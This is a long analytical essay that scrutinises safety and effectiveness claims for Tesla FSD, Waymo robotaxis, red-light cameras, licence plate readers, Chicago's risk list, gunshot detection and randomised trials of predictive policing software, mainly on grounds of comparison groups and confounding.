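Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake, turn at junctions and change lanes on most roads, but a human driver must watch and be ready to take over. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said a car on FSD was ten times safer. The company later excluded Autopilot's miles, which were mostly on motorways, from its figures and lowered its claim to about seven times safer than the average driver, or 85% fewer crashes.

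Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten considered the result misleading marketing. The largest error was that Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with a national rate for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, so the national rate was bound to be higher. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the older comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and Tesla's claimed advantage fell from ten times to about three. The seven-times claim contains the same mismatch and would fall to a little over two if the same correction applies.

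Tesla argues on its website that the tow-away sample is the federal dataset closest in severity to its own airbag crashes, since about 72% of crashes in the broader police-reported sample involve only property damage. That is a fair reason to prefer the tow-away sample. But the tow-away data also record whether airbags deployed, as Reuters points out, so Tesla could have used only the crashes in which they did, and it chose not to.

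Tesla also had no national crash rate for motorways alone, so it estimated one by splitting the overall US rate between motorways and other roads in the proportions it saw among its own manually driven cars. Its "US average" for motorways is therefore based partly on data from Teslas. Koopman adds in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the company's definition of a motorway is unclear.

The comparison is also skewed by the age of the cars. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and most manufacturers have added features such as automatic emergency braking in the years between. Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Reuters the comparison was like boasting that a jet is faster than a World War II bomber. These features can make a large difference even when humans are driving. In Tesla's own figures for human-driven cars in 2025, its early cars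 without such features had about 1.18 airbag crashes per million miles, while its later cars had 0.51, which is 57% lower.

Tesla says, correctly, that the fairest comparison is with other Teslas. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, gives crash counts and mileage by type of road. The table shows the number of crashes per million miles in North America in 2025, counting only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar restraint. The figures for manual driving are for Teslas with modern safety features.

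| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD crash rate | Manual crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Across all roads, the FSD crash rate is 61% lower than the manual rate, but a larger share of FSD driving was on motorways. If the manual drivers had used the same mix of roads, their rate would have been about 0.39, and the FSD rate would have been 49% lower.

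That 49% is the best evidence in Tesla's favour, and some of it may well be a real effect. It is still far below 85%, and the FSD and manual driving it compares also differ in other ways. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and Reuters cites research showing that they often avoid such systems in complicated traffic. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for congestion, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and says readers should not treat the results as "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". The FSD figures also come only from cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group apparently includes older cars.

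Human drivers who supervise the software also deserve some of the credit. Former Tesla staff told Reuters they had seen clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in a crosswalk and the driver took over at the last second. When a driver prevents a crash this way, the mile still counts as a safe one for FSD in the statistics.

A crash that happens just after the driver takes over could be counted against either the driver or FSD. Tesla attributes it to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, which it says allows for the time drivers need to notice a hazard and react. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Neither window is obviously correct, since a driver who has had control for 25 seconds may have caused the crash alone. But the choice could greatly affect the comparison, because Tesla counted only 382 FSD crashes against 12,668 manual ones.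 Moving 100 crashes from the manual column to the FSD column would barely change the manual rate, yet it would cut the gap from 49% to about 35%. Tesla hasn't published how many crashes happened between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD was last active.

Tesla's data may also miss some crashes. The company learns of crashes from data that the car transmits, and it acknowledges in its safety report that poor reception or damage to the car's communication equipment can interfere. The Office of Senator Markey raised this problem for the most severe crashes in a letter of June 2026. Missing crashes would make FSD look safer relative to the national average, which comes from police reports. They matter less in a comparison between Teslas, because crashes in both groups are reported through the same equipment.

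Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the company has since made a similar claim for Europe, of 4.1 times fewer crashes with FSD than in manually driven Teslas, over 63 million miles. European drivers also choose when to use FSD, so the same doubt applies. Tesla could largely settle it by giving free FSD trials to randomly chosen owners and comparing all their crashes with those of the owners who weren't chosen, whether FSD or a person was driving.

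### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo's robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so no driver can take over the difficult parts of a trip. They had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026. In the figures on its website in November 2026, Waymo reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. That rate is 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The rate of crashes with an airbag deployment was also 82% lower than the benchmark, and the rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower.

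The human benchmark uses police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways, because nearly all of the driverless miles are on ordinary streets. It also gives more weight to the parts of each county where the robotaxis drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90% below the San Francisco benchmark, but it would be only 66% below the Phoenix one.

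The comparison counts the same outcome for Waymo's cars and human drivers, such as any crash with a reported injury. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them, which is a debatable adjustment. Without it, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes, which probably understates its reduction in those crashes, because crashes involving its cars are reported more completely than those involving human drivers.

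Waymo also sorts crashes into 11 types, and the reduction appears mostly in types that better driving could prevent. The robotaxis had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 compared with 169, as a careful driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the car in front.

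The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has independently checked the claim with a different method, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the regulator in those years, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read each description and kept those crashes for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, the rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. With so few crashes, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 60% to 76% for that difference.

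Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and they were rear-ended 40% less often.

### What critics still dispute

The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain part of the gap. IIHS also compared Waymo with the whole urban area without giving extra weight to dense districts, which probably understates the benefit in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. An average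 human driver would have had about two crashes over that distance.

Judging which crashes a person would have reported is subjective, and it relies on descriptions written by the companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to reports on all automated cars. The model classed 26.8% of the crashes as possibly reportable, compared with the 21.6% found by the IIHS researchers. If Waymo's count rose by the same proportion, the 68% reduction would become about 61%. The model also tended to adopt the company's framing. Damage locations showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model, working from the descriptions, classed it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

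One objection to crediting automated driving with fewer injuries is that many of the cars are empty. A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to be hurt, and Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In the more serious crashes that Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless cars had people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. These figures compare the severity of crashes and don't show how often they happen.

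Waymo accepts that empty cars account for part of its benefit, but replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. This is a good reply, because the airbag reduction is just as large as the injury reduction. If Waymo's empty cars had caused injuries as often per crash as Jang's occupied cars, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04, and the reduction would fall from 82% to about 72%. Dropping the adjustment for unreported human crashes would lower the reduction further, to about 59%.

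Another complaint is that the average human is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover. Its choice of question seems reasonable to me, but it means the 82% figure can't show that a robotaxi is safer than a careful driver.

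Accounting for the age of the cars greatly weakens Tesla's safety claim but hardly affects Waymo's. In a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

Neither Waymo nor IIHS could match human and robotaxi driving by time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark understates the human crash rate for comparable hours if robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving at night, and overstates it if they drive more by day. This error would have to be very large to account for a reduction of even 59%.

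Waymo's claim is more believable than Tesla's, mainly because Waymo's advantage stays large even after each objection reduces it. Tesla's sevenfold advantage falls to roughly twofold after one correction, and that correction does not account for newer cars or drivers' choices about when to use the system. Outsiders can also check Waymo's claim, because the company publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted.

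The credit belongs to the whole service, which includes new cars, remote staff who advise the software, and a company that decides where to operate. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow. Waymo says that 271 million miles is still too few to detect a difference in fatal crashes alone. Other robotaxi companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so there is no comparable estimate for them.

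## Natural experiments and comparison groups in policing and traffic enforcement

In November 2010 voters in Houston, Texas, banned the city's red-light cameras by 53% to 47%, and the city switched them off immediately. These cameras are automated enforcement, not machine learning. Sensors detect a car entering a junction on red, a camera photographs the number plate, and the owner gets a fine ($75 in Houston). The case is useful because researchers judged the programme both by what happened when the cameras were installed and by what happened when they were removed, and reached very different answers.

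### Houston's cameras go up

Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein, in *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*, studied crashes at 50 camera junctions from 2003 to 2009. At first, Houston usually put a camera on only one of a junction's four approach roads, which let the researchers compare approaches with and without a camera. Their statistical model gave each approach its own normal level of crashes and adjusted for the season, the weather and a general decline over time. They estimated that a single camera reduced crashes on its approach by almost 30%, and that the cameras had prevented about 792 crashes by the end of 2009.

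The 792 is the difference between two simulated totals, 2,230 crashes without the cameras (95% interval 1,518 to 3,167) and 1,438 with them (95% interval 1,061 to 1,913). The total with cameras is close to the 1,413 crashes that happened, but this match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the researchers had fitted the model to those same crashes. Nobody could check the total without cameras.

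The model's estimate of 2,230 crashes without the cameras also looks too high. It works out to about 0.80 crashes a month at each of the 70 camera approaches over 40 months. Those approaches had averaged 0.84 before the cameras were installed, so the estimate implies that crashes would barely have fallen without the cameras.

There was good reason to expect a larger fall. Gallagher and Fisher found that Houston seems to have chosen its junctions largely on their crashes in 2003, an unusually bad year there. Stein, before he co-wrote the favourable study, had advised the police chief against this in early 2006. He and his colleagues recommended 100 junctions based on three years of crashes, and the city used six of them. Between 2003 and 2010, crashes fell by about half both at the chosen junctions and at the 66 worst junctions in San Antonio, which never had cameras.

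### Houston's cameras come down

The referendum was a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes who has the system for reasons largely unrelated to the outcome. The campaigners objected to the cameras as a way of raising money, while the police and the mayor's office wanted to keep them. Nobody chose which cameras to switch off based on recent crash numbers at their junctions. Seven years had also passed since the chance rise in crashes in 2003, so little regression to the mean remained to distort the comparison.

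Gallagher and Fisher applied the difference-in-differences method to police crash records from 2003 to 2014. They mainly compared Houston's camera junctions with Houston junctions that had never had a camera but had similar crash and traffic records. They left out junctions within half a mile of a camera, since drivers might behave differently there too. They also compared Houston's camera junctions with those in Dallas, where the cameras stayed on. The table shows the estimates from the 2017 version of their paper.

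| Comparison group | Side-on crashes after removal | Other crashes after removal | All crashes after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar Houston junctions without cameras | Up 26% | Down 18% | Down 3%, not significant |
| Houston junctions matched on crashes in 2003–2005 | Up 10%, not significant | Down 9%, not significant | Down 3%, not significant |
| Dallas junctions that kept cameras | Almost no change | Down 28% | Down 17%, not significant |

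*You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (Morel, 2020) reports that the published version has almost the same main result, with other crashes down 19%. Side-on crashes make up only about a third of crashes at junctions, so a 26% rise in them and a slightly smaller percentage fall in the rest roughly cancel out.

Red-light cameras change how people drive. Gallagher and Fisher cite an earlier study in which red-light running fell by 67% in the eight months after installation. But most drivers who run a red light do it just after the signal changes, before the cross traffic has started to move, so stopping them prevents fewer collisions than the drop in violations suggests. Some drivers also brake hard to avoid a fine, and the car behind hits them. A city that counted only violations would therefore overestimate how much the cameras improved safety.

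The early and later estimates are closer than they look because they use different units. The early estimate, a fall of almost 30%, applied to one approach road, which had roughly 30% of its junction's crashes. At a junction with a single camera, that is a fall of about 8% or 9% overall. In the Dallas comparison, even a 17% change in total crashes was not statistically significant, so an effect half that size could easily go undetected. Still, all three estimates in the table are unfavourable to the cameras, and Loftis and colleagues claimed much larger reductions at junctions with two cameras, which are harder to reconcile with the later results.

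Injuries matter more than the total number of crashes. In Houston, about 2% of side-on crashes caused an incapacitating injury, compared with about 1% of other crashes at junctions, so cameras could prevent serious injuries without reducing the number of crashes. Gallagher and Fisher looked for this effect and found no sign of it. In their main comparison, injury crashes fell by about 26 a year across all 66 camera junctions after the cameras were turned off, and in the Dallas comparison they hardly changed. These estimates are imprecise, however. When Gallagher and Fisher weighted injuries by their cost, the 95% interval still included a 31% benefit from the cameras, which would have justified the programme.

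### The case for red-light cameras

Most earlier evaluations studied the effect of installing cameras, and their most common method was the empirical Bayes correction. Gallagher and Fisher argue that such studies probably still overestimate the benefit, because cities tend to put cameras at junctions that have just had unusually many crashes. Supporters of cameras have defended the method. *IIHS Report Rebuts Study that Questioned Red Light Cameras* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) describes a report, backed by the insurers' safety institute IIHS, that called it the best method available and criticised a Virginia study for using weaker ones. The Virginia study had found more rear-end crashes with cameras.

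IIHS's *Turning off red light cameras costs lives, new research shows* (2016) compared 14 cities that ended their red-light camera programmes between 2010 and 2014 with 29 cities in the same regions that kept theirs. In the cities that ended their programmes, the rate of fatal crashes caused by red-light running was 30% higher than expected had the cameras stayed on. The rate of all fatal crashes at junctions with signals was 16% higher, which amounted to about 63 extra deaths.

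This is a serious argument, since it uses a comparison group and counts deaths. But fatal crashes are rare at any one set of junctions. Houston's 66 camera junctions had about two deaths a year both before and after the switch-off, so any extra deaths in Houston must have happened elsewhere in the city. IIHS thinks cameras make drivers more careful in general. If so, that would explain extra deaths away from the camera junctions, and Gallagher and Fisher's comparison within Houston would understate the benefit, though their comparison with Dallas would not. Any extra deaths might instead be due to other differences between cities that drop their cameras and cities that keep them, such as how much they spend on traffic police.

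Wider research matches the Houston result on the trade-off between types of crash, but not on injuries. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (Cohn, Kakar and colleagues, 2020) combined 38 studies that had comparison groups. Cameras were associated with 29% fewer side-on injury crashes, 19% more rear-end crashes and 20% fewer injury crashes overall. According to a summary on CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, the review found no significant effect on total crashes across 20 of the studies. Studies that accounted for regression to the mean tended to find smaller falls in side-on injury crashes, and the fall in all side-on crashes was no longer significant in studies that controlled better for confounding. Cohn and colleagues judged only five of the 38 studies to have a low risk of bias.

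The balance may also have changed since 2014. In *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras*, IIHS acknowledges the rear-end crash risk but presents automatic emergency braking as a partial remedy. If it is one, the same camera could do more good among today's cars than it did in Houston. Gallagher himself told Morel that cameras could work at junctions with many side-on crashes year after year.

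I think the claim of 792 prevented crashes is unreliable, and that cameras reduce one kind of crash but increase another. It is still unclear whether they prevent serious injuries.

### Plate readers at 216 police agencies

Mourtgos and Adams, two criminologists and former police officers, studied license plate readers in a 2026 working paper. Police agencies choose when to buy the cameras, and they often buy them because car theft is bad, so the two researchers relied on the fact that agencies started at different times. As they explain in City Journal, they combined the vendor's record of the month in which each of 216 agencies activated its first camera, between 2017 and 2023, with monthly FBI crime data. They compared these agencies with about 1,800 others of similar size.

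In the year after activation, vehicle thefts were about 11% lower than expected from the comparison agencies' figures. The share of thefts that police cleared by arrest was about 16% higher, which would raise an agency's rate from 8.2%, the national rate in 2023, to about 9.5%. Police didn't recover stolen cars sooner overall, but among the cars they did recover, the typical one came back about six hours earlier. Mourtgos and Adams suggest that most recoveries don't involve a camera, because owners find the cars themselves or thieves abandon them.

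Flock Safety supplied the installation records but did not pay for the research. It announced the result in *Independent Study* (2026) under the headline "Vehicle Thefts Fell 11% After Flock Cameras Went Live". The 11% is a difference relative to other agencies. Car theft surged nationally after 2019, so in some of the 216 places thefts may well have risen after the cameras arrived, but by less than elsewhere.

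The company also wrote that arrests rose by 15.9%, but that figure is for the arrest rate, which goes up when thefts fall even if the number of arrests doesn't change. An 11% fall in thefts and a 15.9% rise in the rate would together mean only about 3% more arrests, though this is a rough estimate because the two figures may weight agencies differently. Flock did mention that arrests had begun to rise before the cameras were installed. It left out the finding on recoveries and cited a survey of its own customers instead.

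### What the early rise means

The arrest rate started to climb in the three months before activation. Inactive cameras couldn't have caused this, so something else was happening or the dates were wrong. Mourtgos and Adams list preparatory work, errors in the dates, pilot cameras and a wider campaign against car theft that included buying the cameras. The cameras could still deserve the credit if the explanation is pilot cameras or wrong dates, but if it is a wider campaign, at least some of the credit belongs to the detectives and patrols that came with it. San Francisco, for example, began its crackdown on car break-ins months before its plate readers arrived. Mourtgos and Adams say they can't tell these explanations apart with their data.

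West (2026) argues in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* that the theft figures have the same problem. West works for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that campaigns against plate readers, but the numbers come from the working paper's own tables. Thefts at the adopting agencies were already falling relative to the others in each of the four months before activation. Only 168 of the 216 agencies had data from both before and after activation.

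West also found that the 11% depends on how agencies are weighted. It appears when agencies with more thefts get more weight, but there is no significant change when all agencies are weighted equally or by population, according to Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026). Flock interprets this as a sign that cameras help most where theft is worst, which is plausible because a camera there has more stolen cars to find. But the agencies with the most theft are also the most likely to have bought cameras when theft was unusually high, and to have seen it fall afterwards anyway. A craze for stealing Kias and Hyundais that spread through social media could have produced such peaks, since it hit different places at different times.

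Mourtgos and Adams offer two arguments for crediting the cameras. The reduction lasted all year, so it was probably not a reaction to publicity, and other property crime did not fall by as much, so it was probably not part of a general drop in crime. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither rules out a lasting campaign against car thieves, like the one run by Denver's undercover team, as the cause.

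The paper's most believable estimate is a 5.2% fall in the ratio of vehicle thefts to other property crimes. Using the ratio removes the effect of anything that changes all property crime in a city equally, and before activation the ratio had moved in much the same way at both groups of agencies. Even West accepts that one could see this as credible evidence of an effect. For an agency with 500 vehicle thefts a year, 5.2% is about 26 cars, compared with 55 for the figure that Flock advertises.

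So part of the claimed benefit remains. A reduction of around 5% would be worth having, especially as the typical agency started with six cameras and had 23 after a year. That estimate could still be too high, because the ratio can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of other measures against car theft.

### Older trials and smaller studies

Two randomised trials from more than a decade ago found no fall in theft when police used plate readers, but they tested readers mounted on patrol cars. Lum, Hibdon and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 high-crime spots in two jurisdictions to patrols with the devices in *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011). The patrols had no detectable effect on car crime or crime in general.

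The other trial, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), compared a specialist squad using plate readers with the same squad checking plates by hand and with ordinary patrols. The readers scanned eight times as many plates and led to more arrests and more recovered cars, although recoveries were few, with ten stolen cars found using the readers and five without. But theft fell in the two weeks after the manual checks and not after the plate-reader patrols. A reader can't flag a stolen car until someone reports it, and drivers in the city reported only about a third of thefts within three hours.

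These trials are good evidence that scanning more plates does not automatically reduce theft, but they could have missed a 5% or 11% effect. The Arizona patrols spent only two weeks on each route, and the routes had so few crimes that the researchers would have struggled to detect even a 20% reduction. Fixed cameras also watch a road all day, which a patrol car can't do.

The findings of smaller studies of plate readers have mostly weakened under closer analysis. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* reviews several of these studies. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police seemed to solve more car thefts and robberies where fixed cameras were densest, but the improvement could not be distinguished from chance once researchers allowed for differences between the cases. In Buffalo, New York, violent crime fell after police set up roadblocks with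 plate readers, but researchers found an increase when they adjusted for the season.

Atlantic City, New Jersey, had the best result, with fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes after it expanded its cameras, but it launched another crime-reduction programme in the same month. One of the researchers there acknowledged in City Journal that a citywide before-and-after design could not rule out other explanations.

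### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013 Chicago's police tried focusing on high-risk people instead of places. A computer model used arrest records, including who had been arrested alongside earlier homicide victims, to produce the Strategic Subjects List, which named the 426 people at the highest estimated risk of gun violence. Local commanders received the names and were supposed to arrange preventive contact.

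*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated Chicago's pilot of a list of people predicted to be at high risk of gun violence. It used a quasi-experiment, matching people on the list with similar people who were not on it, without random assignment. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list as a source of suspects. Commanders had little guidance on what else to do with it, so the predictions led to little prevention.

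A before-and-after comparison would have made the list look effective, because Chicago had roughly 500 homicides in 2012 and a little over 400 in 2013. Saunders and colleagues found that the decline had begun before the pilot and that the list did not detectably add to it. Any effect was unlikely to be visible in the citywide figures, though. Even at an extremely high risk of 1% a year, only about four people on the list would otherwise have been killed, and preventing half of those deaths would have cut the city's homicides by about half a percent.

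The matched comparison is a fairer test, but the people on the list may have been in more danger than their matches, because the model picked those it rated as exceptionally high-risk. In that case, the comparison could show no difference even if the list prevented a few shootings. The extra arrests could also partly reflect a higher risk of committing shootings, not just the way officers used the list.

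### Gunshot detection

Gunshot detection systems use microphones and software to detect and locate gunfire and alert the police. Mourtgos and Adams, citing an earlier City Journal article, write that these sensors reliably deliver faster alerts and more evidence but don't always bring the wider benefits cities want. Alert speed is a process measure, and faster alerts help only if officers arrive in time to treat a victim or catch the shooter.

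*Impact of ShotSpotter Technology on Firearm Homicides and Arrests Among Large Metropolitan Counties* (Doucette et al., 2021) studied the best-known gunshot-detection system across 68 counties from 1999 to 2016. Counties that adopted it had no significant change in gun homicides or arrests compared with those that didn't. But the sensors usually cover only a few neighbourhoods, so a real local effect might not show up in a county's total. If a quarter of a county's gun homicides happened within range and the system prevented 10% of those, the total would fall by 2.5%, far too little to distinguish from normal variation between years. Comparing neighbourhoods that got the sensors with similar ones that didn't would be a better test.

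## Randomised trials of predictive policing

Chicago's list ranked people, but most predictive policing software ranks places. It forecasts where burglaries or car thefts are most likely, and police send patrols there. If crime then falls, the cause could be the extra patrols or the software's forecasts of where to send them. A city deciding whether to buy the software needs to know which, because it can send patrols to high-crime places without it.

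### From past crimes to boxes on a map

The best-known method comes from the study of earthquakes. Burglars often return to a street where they have just succeeded, so one burglary raises the risk of another nearby for a while, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided police areas into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and estimated the risk in each one:

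expected crimes per day = background rate + sum of θω × e^(−ωt) over past crimes in the box

Here t is the number of days since each crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the extra risk fades. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary adds 0.02 to the daily rate, tripling it, and about half of the increase is gone after a week.

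The software estimates all these numbers from the past 365 days of crime reports. It calculates how likely each crime is to be an aftershock of an earlier one, uses those probabilities to update θ, ω and the background rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise. Every morning it ranks the boxes and puts the top 20 on a map for each shift.

### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues tested whether the algorithm predicted crime better than the police's own analysts. In Maidstone and Sevenoaks, two districts of Kent, England, an analyst and the algorithm each picked 20 boxes per district for every shift on 58 days in early 2013. The police did not send patrols to either set of boxes, so this test measured only accuracy. The algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% of the target crimes in Maidstone and 6.8% in Sevenoaks, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's. In a similar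 test in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% and the analyst's 2.1%. These are large gains, especially as the boxes covered only about 0.1% of the land in Kent and 1.3% in Southwest.

The researchers also ran a field trial in three Los Angeles divisions to see whether better predictions prevented more crime. Each day the algorithm and an analyst each drew a map, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. They were told to spend any spare time in the boxes marked on their map. The trial covered 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013, counting each division's days separately. The outcome was the number of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars in the whole division.

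Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. The 7.4% comes from a regression of each day's crimes on the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not from a comparison of algorithm days with analyst days. On algorithm days, each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, that slope implies 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, which is 7.4% of the 58 the researchers estimated for a week with no patrols in the boxes.

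The trial randomised which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. On a day with many thefts, officers answer more calls and have less spare time, so patrol time would fall as crime rose even if the patrols prevented nothing. Mohler and colleagues themselves suggest that incoming calls determined how much time officers had. Patrol time also rose during the trial in two of the three divisions, so a downward trend in crime there could be mistaken for an effect of the patrols.

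The paper's crime counts do allow a randomised comparison:

| Division | Algorithm days | Crimes per algorithm day | Analyst days | Crimes per analyst day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 5.58 | 62 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 70 | 8.73 | 82 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 117 | 8.38 | 117 | 8.43 |

(The Southwest figure for analyst days comes from the accuracy test, because the field results leave out shifts on which the analyst drew fewer than 20 boxes.)

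Overall, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval runs from roughly 7% lower to 5% higher. This comparison could miss some benefit if deterrence from an algorithm day carried over into an analyst day. Mohler and colleagues doubt that this happened much and cite evidence that a patrol's effect lasts about two hours.

Even the regression doesn't show that the algorithm beat the analysts. The estimated effect of 1,000 minutes of patrol was 0.98 fewer crimes on algorithm days and 0.47 fewer on analyst days, a difference of 0.51 with a standard error of about 0.67. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom worked on the original trial, put the reductions at 7.4% and 3.5% and wrote that the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm's reduction was larger.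 Yet their introduction describes the trial as evidence that algorithms "double the amount of crime prevented".

The 7.4% reduction is also surprisingly large for the area that officers patrolled. On algorithm days, the boxes contained only 4.2% of the target crimes across the three divisions. In Southwest, they contained 4.7% without patrols and 3.9% with them. If the patrols cut a division's crime by 7.4%, most of the crimes they prevented must have been outside the boxes. The trial did not show this, though it is possible, since a thief who sees a police car may go home for the day.

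Five of the paper's seven authors had a stake in the result. Mohler and Brantingham had co-founded PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing services, and three others sat on its board. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper discloses the PredPol connections in its acknowledgements.

### Shreveport

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own statistical model. It used earlier crimes, calls about disorder and other local data to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in each block-sized square over the next month. Squares with a chance of 40% or more appeared in orange or red on the map. RAND, a research organisation, evaluated the programme in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014).

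The Shreveport trial randomly assigned six police districts to two groups of three for seven months in 2012. Both groups used overtime patrols against property crime. One group sent them to the squares where the model predicted crime, and the other sent them to clusters of recent crimes on an ordinary map. At least as designed, the trial tested the model against existing practice.

Property crime fell by about 40 offences per district in the group with the model and by about 24 in the group without it, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 offences (standard error 53.6) is a 5% fall from the level expected without the model, with a 95% interval very roughly from a 36% fall to a 27% rise. The trial therefore found no significant effect, but it could easily have missed a useful one.

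The programme's delivery was also uneven. Commanders were supposed to agree a common strategy at monthly meetings, but the meetings never took place. In two districts, officers looked for people with serious criminal records and asked residents about recent crimes, while officers in the third concentrated on drugs and truancy. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month at the start to about 400 from September, as staff went on leave or fell ill and volunteers became harder to find.

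RAND estimated that the districts with the model spent 6% to 10% less than the control districts. But this is a saving only if, without the model, they would have used as much overtime as the control districts. Some of the difference may be due to patrols that the police could not staff.

### Philadelphia

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested how police should use crime forecasts. It randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call. The second group added a dedicated marked car, and the third added an unmarked car, often with plain-clothes officers. The fourth group had no access to the forecasts and carried on as usual.

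The software, HunchLab, picked three boxes in each district for an eight-hour shift. The researchers counted crimes in those boxes and the squares next to them, since officers could hardly patrol a single block without driving around it. The property crime phase lasted about three months in the summer of 2015:

| Police response | Property crime compared with usual policing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
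| Marked car | 31% lower | 73% lower to 78% higher |
| Unmarked car | 13% higher | 57% lower to 184% higher |
| Awareness only | 11% higher | 57% lower to 175% higher |

Only the marked-car result was encouraging, and its interval is wide enough to include either a large fall or a large rise in crime. A second phase, on violent crime, found no significant change in any group. Ratcliffe later told a workshop that the 31% reduction amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled boxes, according to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025).

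None of the researchers had a financial interest in the companies behind HunchLab. They acknowledged that the trial had limited the software's performance. The software had to choose three boxes in every district, including quiet ones, and it varied its choices slightly because officers in another city had complained of boredom. On about 40% of days, a typical control district had no property crime during the shift for the software to predict.

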